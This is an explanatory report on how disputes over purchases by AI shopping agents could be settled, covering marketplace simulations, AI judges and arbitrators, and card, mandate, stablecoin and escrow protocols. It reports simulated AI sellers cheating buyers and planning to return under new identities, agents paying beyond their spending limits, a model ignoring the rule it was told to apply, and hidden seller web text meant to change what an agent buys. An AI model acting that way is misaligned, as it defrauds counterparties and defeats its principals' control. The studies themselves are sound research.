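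Guarantees and complaints courts work only when a buyer objects. GPT-5.1 buyers kept returning to sellers who had cheated them, and people may be no better at noticing when their agent makes a poor deal. Anthropic's experiment with its staff is the only trial described here in which people exchanged real goods. The company's stronger model sold items for more than the weaker one did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was $24.18 when the seller had the stronger model and the buyer had the weaker one, and $18.63 when both had the stronger model.

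Twenty-eight participants had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker model in another. When Anthropic asked them to rank the results without telling them which model had produced which, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 preferred the weaker model's, a split that could easily be due to chance. Instructions to bargain hard made no clear difference either. However, everyone had the stronger model in the one market whose goods changed hands, so nobody lost real money by having the weaker one, and someone who had overpaid might have looked more closely.

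Agents can also choose badly without anyone cheating. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulation by Microsoft researchers, customers' agents ordered from restaurants and hired contractors. Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as better quality. The customers and businesses were invented, and the market had no refunds or reviews, although the software allows researchers to add them. As with the duplicate snowboard, any complaint would be against the agent's supplier, and the customer would have to know about the better offers to make it.

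### How far the results agree with eBay

Lei and colleagues asked their GPT-4o sellers about their plans before the sellers acted. Every seller intended to take advantage of the end of the market, when bad ratings would no longer matter, and 63% showed an interest in returning under a new identity. eBay sellers likewise received more negative ratings just before they left. The questions may have suggested some of these ideas, but models of repeated trade predict the same temptation.

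In the simulations, as on eBay, refunds also work better than ratings alone, but the size of the improvement differs widely. In the market that Lei and colleagues built, the combined gains of buyers and sellers rose by 55%, compared with an estimated 2.9% from eBay's buyer guarantee. The eBay estimate is the better guide for a marketplace that already has a working reputation system. Even a new marketplace without one would probably gain less than 55%, because every challenge in the simulation is decided correctly.

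Reputation worked less well in these experiments than on eBay, partly because of how the researchers designed them. Tewolde and colleagues showed players only three rounds of history, and in Erlei and Meub's market, each buyer knew only what had happened to it. Agents acting for real buyers could read thousands of reviews, and the companies that supply the agents could program them to refuse sellers with bad records. The experiments gave no evidence that agents would do this without being told to.

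The choice of model also matters. Lei and colleagues used GPT-4o throughout, the only model that often cooperated without any rules in the simple games. Newer models might have cheated more when ratings were the only deterrent. They might also have made better use of the guarantee, since GPT-4o was among the worst at using mediation. In most of these markets every agent ran on the same model, whereas real markets will mix models of different quality, as Anthropic's market did.

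The researchers also chose the agents' motives through their instructions. Agents told to care only about their own points cheated far more than agents told to be fair, so a high rate of cheating in a simulation is weak evidence of how often real agents will cheat. Comparisons between rules are more reliable, because the instructions stay the same while the rule changes. Even these comparisons are limited, because the simulated agents had no money to lose and no principal who would rewrite their instructions after poor results.

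In every simulated market with a penalty or a refund, the software could identify who had cheated. None of these markets included a case like the $600 customer list, in which both sides acted honestly but disagreed about what "clean" meant. Researchers could test such a case by leaving the word undefined, letting the two agents trade and then argue, and comparing the adjudicator's decision with the views of several data traders who had not seen it.

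## Tests of AI systems as judges and arbitrators

Disputes over a few dollars will be judged automatically or not at all, because human arbitrators cost too much. If an arbitrator costs a marketplace $30 an hour and closes five cases an hour, each ruling costs $6, which is too much to settle a $3 complaint. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, reports that UMA, a blockchain service that settles questions of fact, has a program that answers them for about half a cent each and is right about 90% of the time. At that price a marketplace could judge every complaint, but it would get about one in ten wrong, so it matters whether the errors favour one side and whether anyone can find them.

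### Disputed bets on Polymarket

On Polymarket, people bet on events such as elections and football matches. Each question has a written rule for deciding the outcome, which the site leaves to UMA. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond. If nobody challenges the answer within a set period, between two hours and two days, it stands. Kota puts the share of challenged proposals at about 1.5%. A challenge can lead to a vote, lasting two to four days, by people who hold UMA's digital token. Votes count in proportion to the tokens staked, and voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens.

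Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested whether AI models would reach the same outcomes as UMA on 259 disputed questions that had a final answer. They gave five models the rules and a web search, with instructions to use only information from before UMA's decision. Each model answered three times, and the majority answer counted. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the final outcome on 232 questions (90%), Qwen Max on 231, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 228 and GPT-4o on 203. A version of GPT-4o built for web search matched 185 (71%).

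A model that matches the outcome of a dispute has not necessarily given the right answer. One of Polymarket's disputed questions was whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, and others said it was not one without a tie or matching pieces. Trading on the question exceeded $200 million, and the final answer was "No". The word "suit" was ambiguous, like "clean" in the dispute over the $600 customer list, and a model that answered "No" would be marked correct whether or not that was the better reading. UMA's voters also lose money when they are outvoted, so each has a reason to vote the way they expect the others to, even if they read the rule differently.

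The 90% score is hard to interpret for other reasons. Wen and colleagues told the models to ignore later information but don't describe any filter to enforce this, so a model could have come across the result. A disputed question can close when nobody challenges a second proposal, so some of the 259 questions may never have reached a vote. The researchers also don't report what share of the questions ended in "No", which is the score a program would get by always answering "No".

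Kota's own test used more reliable answers, taken from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange whose staff check each outcome against sources named in advance. Three inexpensive models answered 1,189 questions using the same search results, which Kota filtered by date. The best model, DeepSeek V3, got 82.4% right, compared with 59% for always answering "No". Even with the models combined, accuracy ranged from above 92% in sports and finance to below 67% for questions about companies and cryptocurrencies.

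Newer models would probably do better on both tests. But *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket prices from October, describes UMA's token holders as still deciding Polymarket's disputes.

### Following the law

Researchers can design legal experiments so that the right answer is known in advance. Eric Posner, a law professor, and Shivam Saran have twice given AI models cases that other researchers had already tested on American federal judges. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used an appeal against a war crimes conviction. Some versions described the defendant as remorseful and others as defiant, which should not have affected the legal question. Some included a precedent for upholding the conviction and others a precedent for overturning it. The 31 judges were more lenient toward the remorseful defendant and gave the precedent little weight. GPT-4o mostly followed the precedent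 and ignored the remorse, much as law students did in the same experiment.

The second case involved a passenger hurt in a car crash who had suffered $750,000 worth of pain and other non-financial harm. Kansas law limited such damages to $250,000 and Nebraska law did not, so the judge had to choose which state's law applied. Half the versions used a rule, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. The other half used a standard, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experiment's designers took this to be the state where both parties lived. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran GPT-5 on this case 200 times and compared it with 61 judges and seven other models.

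| Who decided | Rulings that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

The judges applied the Kansas limit in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%. Posner and Saran suspect that many judges thought the limit unjust to a badly injured woman. They also doubt that the standard has only one right answer, since it requires judges to weigh several connections to each state. If Posner and Saran are right, some of the judges' supposed errors were reasonable, and the gap between judges and models is smaller than it appears in the table.

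GPT-4.1's 50% is the most worrying figure for anyone who wants to automate dispute resolution. The model always followed the standard and never the rule. It seems to have applied the law of the parties' home state regardless of its instructions. A human judge with that habit would get some cases wrong, but a marketplace using GPT-4.1 would have gotten every case under the rule wrong, and its rulings would have looked consistent.

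The perfect scores apply to cases where the law determines the answer. Many disputes between agents will be of this kind, such as whether a payment exceeded a spending limit. "Clean", however, works like a standard, and no experimenter has fixed what it requires. GPT-5 might read the word the same way 200 times out of 200. Traders could plan around that reading, but they could not tell from consistency alone whether it matched how the data trade uses the word.

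### The same dispute, a different winner

Models have been much less consistent on harder cases. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 study by Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme, who asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 to decide who should win various legal disputes. Some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions, even at the setting meant to minimize randomness. Newer models may be more consistent.

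The choice of model can also change who wins. Three people from Kleros, a company that settles disputes with randomly chosen online jurors, describe a test of AI models in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*. The test used 99 real claims by customers of Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, and gave each model the same files and rules as the human jurors. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in 3 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to what the jurors had done.

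The next version, Opus 4.8, agreed with Opus 4.7 on 88 of the 99 cases. Ten of the 11 changed rulings went from the customer to Lemon, and Lemon's win rate rose from 86% to 95%. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card unused since 2022, and Lemon had no record showing that the customer had approved it. Opus 4.7 ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 also found Lemon's defence weak but ruled that the customer still had to prove the fraud. Kleros sells a competing service, but it has published the data. The test doesn't show which version was right, since the burden of proof is a policy choice that neither Lemon nor its customers made.

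A company that knows how a model rules can name it in its standard contract, just as firms strike generous arbitrators from a list. At half a cent per ruling, a firm could run 10,000 of its past disputes through five models for $250 and pick the model that favoured the firm most. A customer with one complaint has no such set of cases for testing models.

The order in which an AI judge reads the arguments may also affect its decision. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the original judges had disagreed. Some models wrote arguments for each side and others acted as judges. The researchers varied the order in which the model judges read the arguments, to test whether being read first or second helps a party.

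Tests outside law show how much the order of presentation can affect a verdict. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models compared pairs of texts in both orders. When they had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the steadiest model and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could be chance. The texts in these tests may have been about equally good, so order probably matters less when one side is plainly right. A marketplace can also easily check for the problem by running every case in both orders, and can send a case to a person if the winner changes.

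Suttle and Lillis also measured how much a ruling depends on the skill of whoever argues the case. A judge has to be open to good arguments, but a large seller should not win because it pays for a better model to write them. Parties may also try to sway an automated judge through what they submit, so these judges are probably more accurate on cases prepared by researchers than in real disputes.

There is less evidence on whether AI judges favour machine-written text, or text from their own model family. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), which describes a system for solving visual puzzles, lists as a limitation that its judge may favour answers formatted like the judge's own, but does not measure the effect. A direct test would have several models argue the same side of the same dispute in writing, then check whether each judge favours the version from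 its own family.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched the best-known AI system in private adjudication, which does not decide cases alone. It handles construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses, and both sides must agree to use it. According to *International Arbitration* (2026), an article by the law firm Akin Gump, developers trained the system on more than 1,500 of the association's construction awards.

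The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal sources, and the software summarises them. Each party can correct the summaries. The software then analyses the main issues, and a human arbitrator can edit the analysis and give feedback. Next, the software drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises as needed and signs. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties never see the software's analysis or its draft award. They therefore can't tell whether the arbitrator changed the result or only the wording.

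That page reports that early cases finished 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. Akin Gump reported a larger projected time saving, with cases taking 30–45 days instead of the usual 60–75. The association says it checks the tool for reliability and bias, but its page does not give the number of cases decided with the tool or its accuracy. Without these figures, outsiders cannot compare the tool with an ordinary arbitrator.

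The quality of the awards depends largely on how carefully the human arbitrator reads the draft. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's conclusion even when it is wrong. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision has already set aside an arbitral award for relying too heavily on AI. Gorer also points out that a model trained on past awards may repeat any slant in them, and that small cases could be left to software while large ones keep full human attention. The American Arbitration Association says in *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* (June 2026) that the human arbitrator remains responsible for the award. It could support this by publishing how often arbitrators change the winner or the sum in the draft. It could also have a second arbitrator decide a sample of cases without seeing the draft,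 to show how much the draft influences the first. eBay could use the same test.

The association planned to extend the tool to other disputes later in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the association eventually expects to include consumer and employment cases, in which parties that arbitrate often face people with a single claim. The association's page still gives results only for construction. The law firm Dechert describes a simulator, due in June 2026, that uses the same software to predict rulings in commercial and construction cases. A company that ran every complaint through the simulator could settle those it was likely to lose. Its customers could use the simulator too, but most would have only one complaint to run.

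A month is a long wait for a $600 dispute, and the arbitrator's time would still cost a large part of the sum. The process suits larger deals between firms better, such as a $20,000 order for server hardware.

### When the judge and a litigant share a model

Arbitrators normally have to disclose ties to either party, but the disclosure rules were not written for cases where an AI judge and one party's agent run on the same model. According to Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, a summary of an article in The Verge, the association's tool runs on OpenAI's models, and so do many agents that could end up in disputes.

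In the $600 case, a judge running on the same model as the buyer's agent may see nothing wrong with the agent's failure to ask what "clean" meant, since the judge might not have asked either. If the seller's agent runs on a different model, this shared habit favours the buyer. If all three run on the same model, neither side gains an advantage, but they may agree on a reading of "clean" that no data trader would accept, and the agents' matching accounts would make the ruling look well supported.

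Using a different model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Kota measured the correlations between the errors of the three models in the Kalshi test, which came from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta. The correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. Two copies of the same model would probably share more errors.

Having the judge and a party's agent come from the same company is a separate problem from having them run on the same model. A supplier that only rents its model to an arbitration body has nothing to gain from one ruling about a customer list. It would care about a long series of rulings that agents must ask what a vague word means, because buyers could then claim refunds from whoever supplied an agent that didn't ask. The supplier also decides when to update the judge. Lemon's win rate rose by nine points with a new version of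 Claude, and an outsider could not easily have told whether the change was deliberate. If a platform supplies both the judge and the buyer's or seller's agent, it effectively rules on its own product.

Arbitration providers could extend their existing conflict checks to cover this. Gorer describes a conflict checklist that the association's software proposes and the parties review. For agent disputes, the list would need to include each agent's model and the company that supplies it, so that the provider could pick a judge from a supplier that neither side uses. This is practical while several companies sell models of similar quality. It would not help on a platform that requires everyone to use the platform's own agent and judge.

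### Panels, written reasons and human appeals

The Kleros team's main remedy is a panel of different models, which some proposals for agent disputes also use. If three judges were each right 82% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, their majority vote would be right 91% of the time. Kota's panel, which gave more weight to confident answers, reached only 83.4%, one percentage point better than its best member, because the models often failed on the same questions. Accuracy fell to about 76% when the models could read each other's answers and revise their own. Kota attributes the drop to confident models persuading others to abandon correct answers.

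A panel also can't correct a leaning that most of its members share. In the Lemon cases, a majority vote of ChatGPT 5.5 and the two versions of Claude would have favoured the customer in at most 7 of the 99 claims. Opus 4.7 alone favoured the customer in at least twice as many, which was closer to the human jurors' decisions.

Disagreement within a panel is more useful as a warning. Kota's three models were unanimous and all confident on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. The panel was therefore right on only about 71% of the rest. The difference matters for a guarantee like the one Lei and colleagues simulated, where false challenges become profitable once the adjudicator wrongly upholds more than one in eight. A judge with Kota's 17% overall error rate in disputes with honest sellers would exceed that limit, but one that ruled only when the panel was unanimous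 and confident would stay well below it.

Written reasons show what standards a judge applies. By reading the newer Claude's explanations, the Kleros team learned that it had changed ten rulings because it took a stricter view of what a customer must prove. Reasons are less useful for detecting bias. The judges in the war crimes experiment never mentioned sympathy for the defendant in their explanations, even though it affected their rulings, and a model that favours whichever side it reads first is unlikely to mention that either. Detecting such bias requires changing one feature of a case and running it again, which is easy with software and nearly impossible with a human judge.

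An appeal to a person is the strongest safeguard but also the least affordable for small disputes. If every case outside Kota's unanimous group went to an arbitrator at $6 a ruling, the average cost would be about $3.20 per dispute, which is more than a $3 complaint is worth. But one human ruling can cover many cases that depend on the same question. If a marketplace has 1,000 complaints about duplicates in cheap customer lists, a $200 hearing before an experienced data trader on what "clean" means would cost 20 cents per complaint. Software could then apply the answer to the other complaints, as long as buyers and sellers can read the ruling and object if their own deal used the word differently.

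## The rules and protocols for agent purchases in 2026

An AI judge, however accurate, can return a buyer's money only if it has authority over the payment or the seller. During 2026, card networks, AI companies, blockchain developers and arbitration providers wrote rules or technical protocols for purchases by agents. By early December, companies were using some of these, while others were only announcements or drafts.

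| Rule or protocol | Written by | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for agent purchases | Visa | In force |
| Agent Pay | Mastercard | In use |
| Cover for agents' mistakes | American Express | Announced |
| ChatGPT Wallet | OpenAI, with the three card networks | Open to some American subscribers |
| AP2, for signed mandates | Google, now under the FIDO Alliance | Open specification, still in development |
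| x402, for stablecoin payments | Coinbase | In use |
| ERC-8183, for escrow | Ethereum developers | Proposed standard |
| Legal Context Protocol | American Arbitration Association and partners | Presented in June |
| Plan for AI and human jurors | Circle | Not live when described in October |
| ADRP, for disputes over agents' deals | One author, at the company SwarmSync | Individual draft |

### Paying the $600 by card

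The law firm FBT Gibbons found that by April 2026 Visa's rules had express provisions on agents, while Mastercard's public processing rules did not mention them. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) summarises the October 24 edition of Visa's rules. Before an agent can pay, its provider must verify the cardholder's identity and get the cardholder's consent. Each instruction needs an expiry date, and the agent may use only criteria that the cardholder has set. An order confirmation must stay available for at least 120 days, and Visa can disqualify a provider.

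The same edition makes the cardholder responsible for the provider's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", according to the wording quoted in TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*. Visa says its rules govern its client financial institutions, so the clause does not bind shoppers directly. It applies to them through the terms they accept, and Visa requires an acknowledgement of responsibility, according to TinyFish.

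If the owner in the $600 dispute had paid by Visa, he would have to claim that the list did not match its description, as he would if he had bought it himself. The order confirmation would repeat the word "clean". The bank's file would have no set place for his instruction or for the agent's reasons for accepting the offer, because Visa's and Mastercard's public dispute guides provide for neither, as TinyFish points out. Bankers know about this gap. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes a November conference panel that discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated, since a bank may see only what the agent spent.

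Suppose instead that he had capped spending at $400 and the agent paid $600 anyway. The provider would have broken Visa's rules, and Visa could remove it from the network. But the cardholder would still be responsible for the payment under those rules, so he would probably have to recover the extra $200 from the provider. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that even a provider that follows the network's rules can face claims from customers for exceeding its authority. Such cases should be rare if the technical controls work. According to FBT Gibbons, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets shops recognise approved agents, blocks payments beyond the shopper's limits.

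Mastercard governs agents mainly through Agent Pay, a programme in which registered agents pay with tokens that stand in for the card number. Its published principles include clear user intent, secure credentials and agents that others can verify. Chargeflow points out that they do not cover who is liable or how disputes work. In September Mastercard added a score that estimates the likelihood that an agent started a payment, which is still being tested in the United States. A bank that doesn't know an agent was involved would not think to ask for the agent's instructions.

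Agent purchases also fit badly into the networks' two categories of card payment, those the cardholder makes and those a shop makes later with the cardholder's earlier permission, such as a monthly subscription. An agent may buy from a shop it chose, days after being instructed. The cardholder isn't there to pass a security check, and the shop has no earlier permission to rely on. FBT Gibbons writes that banks have to classify complaints about such purchases without clear guidance, although the buyer's rights depend on the category. PPC Land's *Visa builds payment infrastructure for AI agents to shop on your behalf* reports that Visa is developing dispute rules for agents, partly because banks expect calls from customers whose agents misunderstood them. The October rules contained no separate dispute procedure.

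Goodwin expects sellers to bear most of the losses, and a shop with too many chargebacks can lose its payment account. A buyer who dislikes what the agent chose has a reason to report it as a faulty delivery, since that could bring a refund. Large shops can pass this risk to the agent's provider by contract, but a small data seller probably could not. *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, by the payment processor Worldpay, also finds that liability between shop, bank and agent platform is largely unresolved except in cases of plain fraud.

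American Express committed in early 2026 to take on some of this loss itself by covering erroneous purchases by registered agents on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. This might have paid for the second snowboard that an Anthropic employee's agent bought him, which ordinary purchase protection would not have. American Express is better placed to offer this than Visa or Mastercard because it issues many of its cards itself, while the other two leave that to banks. The value of the promise depends on what counts as an error. An agent that orders the wrong size has plainly made one, but this is less clear for the agent that bought a "clean" list, because it used its owner's own word. If the definition is broad, buyers could return anything they regret by blaming the agent.

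These arrangements have had little use so far. Chargeflow reports that Visa's partners had completed hundreds of real agent purchases in controlled pilots by December 2025. In July 2026 Visa announced live purchases from independent European merchants. TinyFish counts more than 30 participating card issuers and four merchants, including the travel site lastminute.com. Visa says passkeys secured all of these transactions and tied each one to a verified user and an explicit instruction. This is good evidence that a bank can tell who is paying and through which agent, but successful purchases do not show how banks would treat a customer whose agent had misunderstood the instruction.

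### ChatGPT Wallet and the final click

OpenAI avoided some of these problems by having a person approve every payment. It launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. At first it is open only to American Pro subscribers who are at least 18 and have an eligible US card. They approve each payment with a biometric check such as Face ID, and neither the agent nor the shop sees the card details. Wagman (2026) writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that OpenAI's terms leave delivery and returns to the shops and preserve existing card protections. Buyers therefore dispute a Wallet purchase through the same chargeback process as any other card purchase.

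Approval would probably have stopped the purchase of the second snowboard, since its owner would have recognised the model. It would have done little for the owner of the $600 list, who would have seen "clean customer list, $600" on his screen and confirmed it because that was what he wanted. He would also have found it harder to blame the agent afterwards, having accepted the seller's description himself.

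Many shoppers seem to prefer approving each purchase for now. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that consumers are still hesitant to let agents spend their money. Wagman expects the approval step to disappear anyway, because an agent that needs permission for every purchase only speeds up checkout. OpenAI plans to add spending limits and pre-approved purchases but has given no date. Goodwin sees the same trade-off for all providers, since asking users to review a shop's terms before each purchase would reduce disputes but make the product less attractive. Once users approve an instruction in advance instead of each purchase, the outcome of disputes will depend on the record of that instruction.

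### What a signed mandate proves

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) standardises that record by dividing it into signed mandates. An intent mandate records what the principal asked for, a cart mandate lists the items and the price, and a payment mandate authorises the payment. Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, in April 2026, and the protocol is still in development.

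The signatures are cryptographic. The signer's device uses a secret key to compute a code from the text, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. The check fails if even one character of the text has changed.

In the $600 case, the owner might sign an instruction to buy "one clean customer list, at most $600, by Friday". His agent agrees a deal, and the cart mandate lists "one clean customer list, $600". If the owner is present, he approves the cart as well. If he isn't, his signature covers only the instruction. A program can then verify that the signatures are genuine, the price is within the limit and the deadline has not passed. The purchase passes every check even though 8% of the entries turn out to be duplicates, because the signed text doesn't define what the owner or the seller meant by "clean".

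Mandates would help more if the wording had changed along the way. If the owner had asked for a list "without duplicates" and the cart said "clean", the two documents would show that his own agent had dropped the requirement, so his complaint would be against the agent's supplier, not the seller. The signatures also protect against tampering, such as hidden text on a seller's web page meant to change what the agent buys. FBT Gibbons explains that the mandates counter this by binding the purchase to what the buyer originally specified.

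Many failures leave no mismatch for a program to find. Wagman imagines a user who asks an agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts an offer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. Every payment was authorised, and every merchant delivered what the agent had ordered. Goodwin gives another example of an authorised but wrong purchase, a connecting flight that meets all the user's conditions but leaves one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The traveller would never have thought to write down that he needed to catch his second flight.

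Wagman would have the mandate also record the user's priorities, the trade-offs the user accepts, and the situations in which the agent must ask, for example "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". A program could enforce such a condition. But Goodwin observes that nobody can specify every contingency, and a principal who had to write a page of conditions for a $600 purchase might prefer to make it himself.

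A fuller mandate would also reveal more to whoever reads it. A seller who can see that the buyer's limit is $600 has little reason to accept $500. In March 2026, Mastercard and Google announced Verifiable Intent, a format that links the user's identity, instruction and purchase in one tamper-resistant record and allows only selected parts to be disclosed. An adjudicator could then see the user's spending limit while the seller could not. Banks and platforms would still have to agree to accept such records in their dispute procedures.

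### Stablecoin payments without a way back

Some agents pay in stablecoins, which do not pass through a card network. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created x402, a payment protocol named after a web status code reserved for payments. An agent requests a file, the website replies with a price, the agent sends a signed stablecoin payment, and the website delivers the file. FBT Gibbons explains that the payment settles instantly and that neither side has a right to reverse it. If the owner's agent had bought the list this way, the seller would have had the $600 before anyone could count the duplicates, and only the seller could have decided to return it.

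Many stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens or undo a transfer, but FBT Gibbons writes that most require a request from a court or the police, so this power does not help a buyer with an ordinary complaint. An agent that chooses x402 because it is fast gives up its principal's dispute rights, possibly without the principal knowing. Firms could avoid this by telling their agents which payment methods to use for which amounts.

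Buying in small pieces can limit the risk. Suppose the list has 10,000 entries and the agent buys it in 100 batches at $6 each. If half of the email addresses are dead, the agent will notice in the first batch and stop, having lost $6. Duplicates are harder to catch because the two copies of an entry usually land in different batches. If the entries are in random order and 8% repeat an earlier one, then after the agent has spent $300 on half the list, only about 4% of the entries it has bought will be repeats.

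### Escrow with a paid evaluator

ERC-8183, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, withholds payment until an evaluator has judged the seller's work. The buyer locks $600 in a program and names the evaluator, and the seller delivers the list. The program pays the seller if the evaluator approves the list and refunds the buyer if the evaluator rejects it. The program carries out the decision even if the evaluator is wrong, so the buyer and seller need to trust the evaluator instead of each other.

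The evaluator can be a program, a person or an AI model. A program could count the duplicates but could not judge whether 8% is too many, which an experienced data trader could do. At $30 an hour, a possible rate for human arbitrators, a fee of 2% of the price, or $12, would pay for 24 minutes of the trader's time. An evaluator paid only for approvals has a reason to approve poor work.

An evaluator could also collude with sellers by approving worthless deliveries and sharing the proceeds. Suppose it handles 30 jobs a month, each worth $600, and earns a $12 fee on each that is all profit. At the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, its future fees are worth 30 × $12 × 9 = $3,240. If each job stays in escrow for a month, the evaluator controls $18,000 at any time, far more than it would lose by cheating. If each job takes only five days, it controls $3,000, slightly less than it would lose.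 Quick decisions therefore make an evaluator safer to use. But the calculation assumes that a dishonest evaluator cannot come back under a new name, and a good reputation costs only a few cents to fake on the open registries that agents use.

### Arbitration written into the deal

An arbitrator has no power over a seller who never agreed to arbitrate, and the two agents in the $600 case did not discuss how to handle a dispute. The American Arbitration Association and its partners presented the Legal Context Protocol in June 2026. Attaching an arbitration agreement to every deal would let the owner bring his complaint to a neutral body, but it would not define "clean" or make a human hearing affordable for a $600 dispute.

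Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, described a plan in October 2026 for AI and human jurors to decide disputes, but the system was not live at the time. Taobao's juries could rely on the platform to move the money, but an x402 payment on its own leaves nothing to freeze, so jurors would need escrow, a deposit or the issuer's cooperation to enforce a decision.

Stone (2026), in *ADRP*, sets out the most detailed procedure. ADRP stands for Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol, and the document is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet. Anybody can submit such a draft, and this one expires on March 8, 2027. It covers only deals between American businesses. If both firms in the $600 case were American and had adopted it, the dispute would run as follows:

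1. Before trading, each principal signs an arbitration mandate that names the pool of arbitrators, the governing law and the fees.
2. An outside payment company holds the buyer's $600 in escrow.
3. The buyer's agent may flag a problem, but only its principal, or a delegate he has appointed, can file a dispute. He has 72 hours, and if he does nothing, the seller gets the money.
4. He pays a filing fee of 10% of the price, or $60.
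5. A panel of AI arbitrators, drawn at random from the pool, aims to rule within four hours. It can pay the seller, refund the buyer or split the money.
6. Either side can appeal within 12 hours for a further $90. A new panel of five then decides, at least four of them must agree, and their ruling is final.

Deals above $1,000 go to human arbitrators, who have 24 hours.

Stone separates disputes that a program can settle from those that need judgement. A program checks whether someone altered the records, whether the agent exceeded its mandate, and whether its authority had expired or been revoked. Arbitrators decide whether the quality was good enough, what an unclear specification meant, and whether the goods suited the buyer's purpose. The $600 case belongs with the arbitrators because the cart mandate didn't include a check that software could run on delivery, such as a limit of 1% duplicates.

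This division is sensible, but a program can detect that an agent exceeded its mandate without determining who should pay for the breach. In the server hardware case described by Reid and colleagues, where the limit changed during the negotiation, software would detect the breach and immediately direct the escrow, without anyone considering the seller's position.

The filing fee is refundable if the filer wins. If he loses with no new evidence, he forfeits all of it. Suppose the owner wants his full $600 back and has a probability p of getting it. Filing pays when

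600p > 60(1 − p),

so his chance of winning must exceed 60/660, or about 9%. If he brings new evidence and still loses, he forfeits only half the fee, and the threshold falls to about 5%. The draft also pays the arbitrators 2% of the price from the loser's side. If the owner had to cover that $12 too, the 9% would rise to about 11%.

The fee depends on the price of the deal, not the size of the loss. If the owner wants only $48 for the duplicates, he still has to risk $60, so he needs at least a 56% chance of winning to break even. In Stone's worked example, a buyer who recovers 70% of the price still forfeits half of the fee. If arbitrators treated a $48 award the same way, the owner would keep only $18 of it and would need a 77% chance. Buyers with small losses would do better to demand the whole price back.

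The 9% threshold also applies to dishonest buyers. A groundless $600 claim is profitable if the panel wrongly upholds more than one in eleven such claims, and the AI panel in Kota's test of prediction markets was wrong about one time in six. Stone suggests limiting each principal's filings to 0.5% of its transactions over the past 30 days. A firm would then need 200 purchases a month to file one dispute, so a small business could never use the system. A company with 100,000 purchases could file 500 disputes.

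Stone's company, SwarmSync, chooses the arbitrators in the pool. Arbitrators are then drawn at random, so neither side can pick or strike names, as brokerage firms do to gain an advantage over their customers. But a company that wants sellers to adopt its system has a reason to leave out arbitrators who often rule against sellers. Stone acknowledges that a single operator could dominate the pool and leaves a decentralised alternative to a later version.

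In the worked example, the seller bears most of the loss from a misunderstanding. A small business sends an agent to book a $250 hotel room in Portland without naming the state. The owner means Oregon, but the agent books a room in Maine. The agent flags the problem, and the owner files a dispute. The panel returns $175 to him and leaves the hotel $75, although the hotel provided exactly the room the agent ordered. The company that supplied the agent loses nothing, because only the two principals are parties to the dispute. The same split in the $600 case would give the owner $420, less $30 of his filing fee.

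Nobody has documented any use of ADRP, and parts of the draft contradict each other. In one table, the buyer gets a refund if the arbitrators miss their deadline, but the recommendation in the text is to keep the money in escrow and appoint new arbitrators. Stone calls for a 90-day trial before release, partly to find out whether principals will write criteria that software can check. He developed the draft with a panel of nine AI agents. One estimated a 25% chance that a typical mandate would contain good enough criteria, and another estimated 35% to 45%. These are guesses, but even the higher one implies that many disputes would go to arbitrators.

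### Who bears the loss

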